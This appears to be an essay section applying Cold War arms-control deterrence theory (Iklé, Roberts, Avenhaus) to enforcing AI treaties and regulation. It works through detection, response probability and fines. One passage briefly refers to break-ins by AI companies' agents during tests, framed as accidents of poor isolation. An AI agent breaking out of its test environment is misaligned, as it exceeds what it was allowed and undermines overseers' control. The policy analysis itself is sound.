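No court can fine the United States or China for training a forbidden model, so some other penalty would have to deter them. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Fred Iklé, a RAND analyst who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argues that the risk of detection may not deter a state unless it fears consequences that outweigh its gain. He considers four: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the earlier balance, and measures that go beyond restoring it.

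Iklé developed the argument in *After Detection, What?*, a 1961 article in Foreign Affairs. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his pessimism. Iklé thought that world opinion would fade too quickly to do much, and that economic sanctions would influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought the injured country might decide it had more important things to do than punish a violation it could no longer prevent.

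Iklé's point about restoring the balance follows from the deterrence condition. If the other side only takes back what the violator gained, $f$ is zero and the threshold $g/(g+f)$ is 1, so detection would have to be certain. He summed up the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The threshold falls below 1 only if the punishment leaves the violator worse off than before the violation.

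The punishment also has to happen. If detection leads to a response with probability $r$, and the violator otherwise keeps its gain, the condition becomes

$$q\,d\,r \ge \frac{g}{g+f}.$$

Suppose the threshold is 25 per cent and inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation. If the violator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that anyone will respond, the combined chance of detection and response is only 18 per cent. Better sensors could raise it to 20 per cent at most. Once the response is the weakest part, further spending on verification is wasted, as Iklé warned.

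He expected the response to be hard to keep credible because it also hurts the injured country, which would have to spend more on defence and accept a riskier arms race. An AI agreement would have the same problem. A government could answer a forbidden training run by resuming its own training, but this would only restore the balance, and would not do even that if the violator were months ahead. It could punish the violator by refusing to sell it AI chips, but its own chip companies would lose sales and lobby against the ban.

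Writing forty years after Iklé, Roberts finds that governments had acquired some of the tools Iklé found lacking. By then the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with commissions or international bodies for dealing with suspected violations. An American negotiator credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to an agreement in the 1990s. But Roberts describes two difficulties that Iklé did not foresee.

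As more countries joined treaties, fewer members felt threatened by any one violation. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. Allies had also come to doubt American evidence after the United States failed to convince them that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Asia. Roberts adds that doubting the evidence can be convenient for a government that doesn't want to act on it.

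Negotiators of an AI agreement could reduce both difficulties before they sign. They could agree on which findings would trigger which response, so that members don't have to argue about it in a crisis. They could also favor evidence that every member can check, such as joint inspectors' chip counts, over one member's secret intelligence. Neither step would force a reluctant government to respond. Iran's referral to the UN Security Council in September 2026 followed a written procedure and rested on an international agency's reports, but the council was still unlikely to act.

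### Do companies and governments calculate like this?

Officials and political scientists have long complained that these models treat a state as a potential cheat even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that a model has to include the option of cheating to show that complying is the better choice. Including it implies nothing about what a particular state intends. An honest state also benefits from this analysis, because its rivals can trust it without judging its character.

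A more serious complaint is that many violations are not choices. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) itself distinguishes inspection games from quality control and the prevention of random accidents, where no adversary acts strategically. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents look more like accidents, since neither company wanted them to happen.

Fines can still affect how careful a company is, where $g$ is the money it saves by taking fewer precautions. If isolating its tests properly would cost €10 million and the fine is €600 million, the precaution is worth paying for when the chance of discovery is above $10/610$, or 1.6 per cent. That is much easier to achieve than 25 per cent, but the fine has this effect only if managers realise that the precaution is missing. The break-ins are poor evidence of whether fines work, because they happened before the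 European Commission could fine anyone under the Act.

Companies also don't know the true values of $q$ and $d$, so they act on what they believe, which is one more reason to publish inspection figures. The responses of Danish taxpayers to audit letters, and of Gujarat's dirtiest plants to honest audits, support this. But taxpayers and factory owners face such decisions every year, while an AI company may face its most tempting one only once.

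The model fits governments least well. A leader may value prestige or survival above anything that sanctions can take away, and officials can disagree about what their own country gains from cheating. Nobody could have used $g/(g+f)$ to predict that Iraq would keep obstructing inspectors after it had suspended its weapons programmes, incurring the penalties for a violation without the benefit.

The numbers are more useful for finding rules that depend on goodwill. If a company that weighed the gain from a violation against the expected penalty would profit from breaking the rule, the regulator is relying on the company's honesty, its reputation or its fear of an accident. These may be enough for years, as they are for many laws that people obey without thinking about the police. They are least dependable when a competitor seems about to win and the gain from a violation suddenly grows. If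 the gain rose to €600 million under the same law and regulator, the company in the first example would have to expect discovery half the time to be deterred, twice as often as before.
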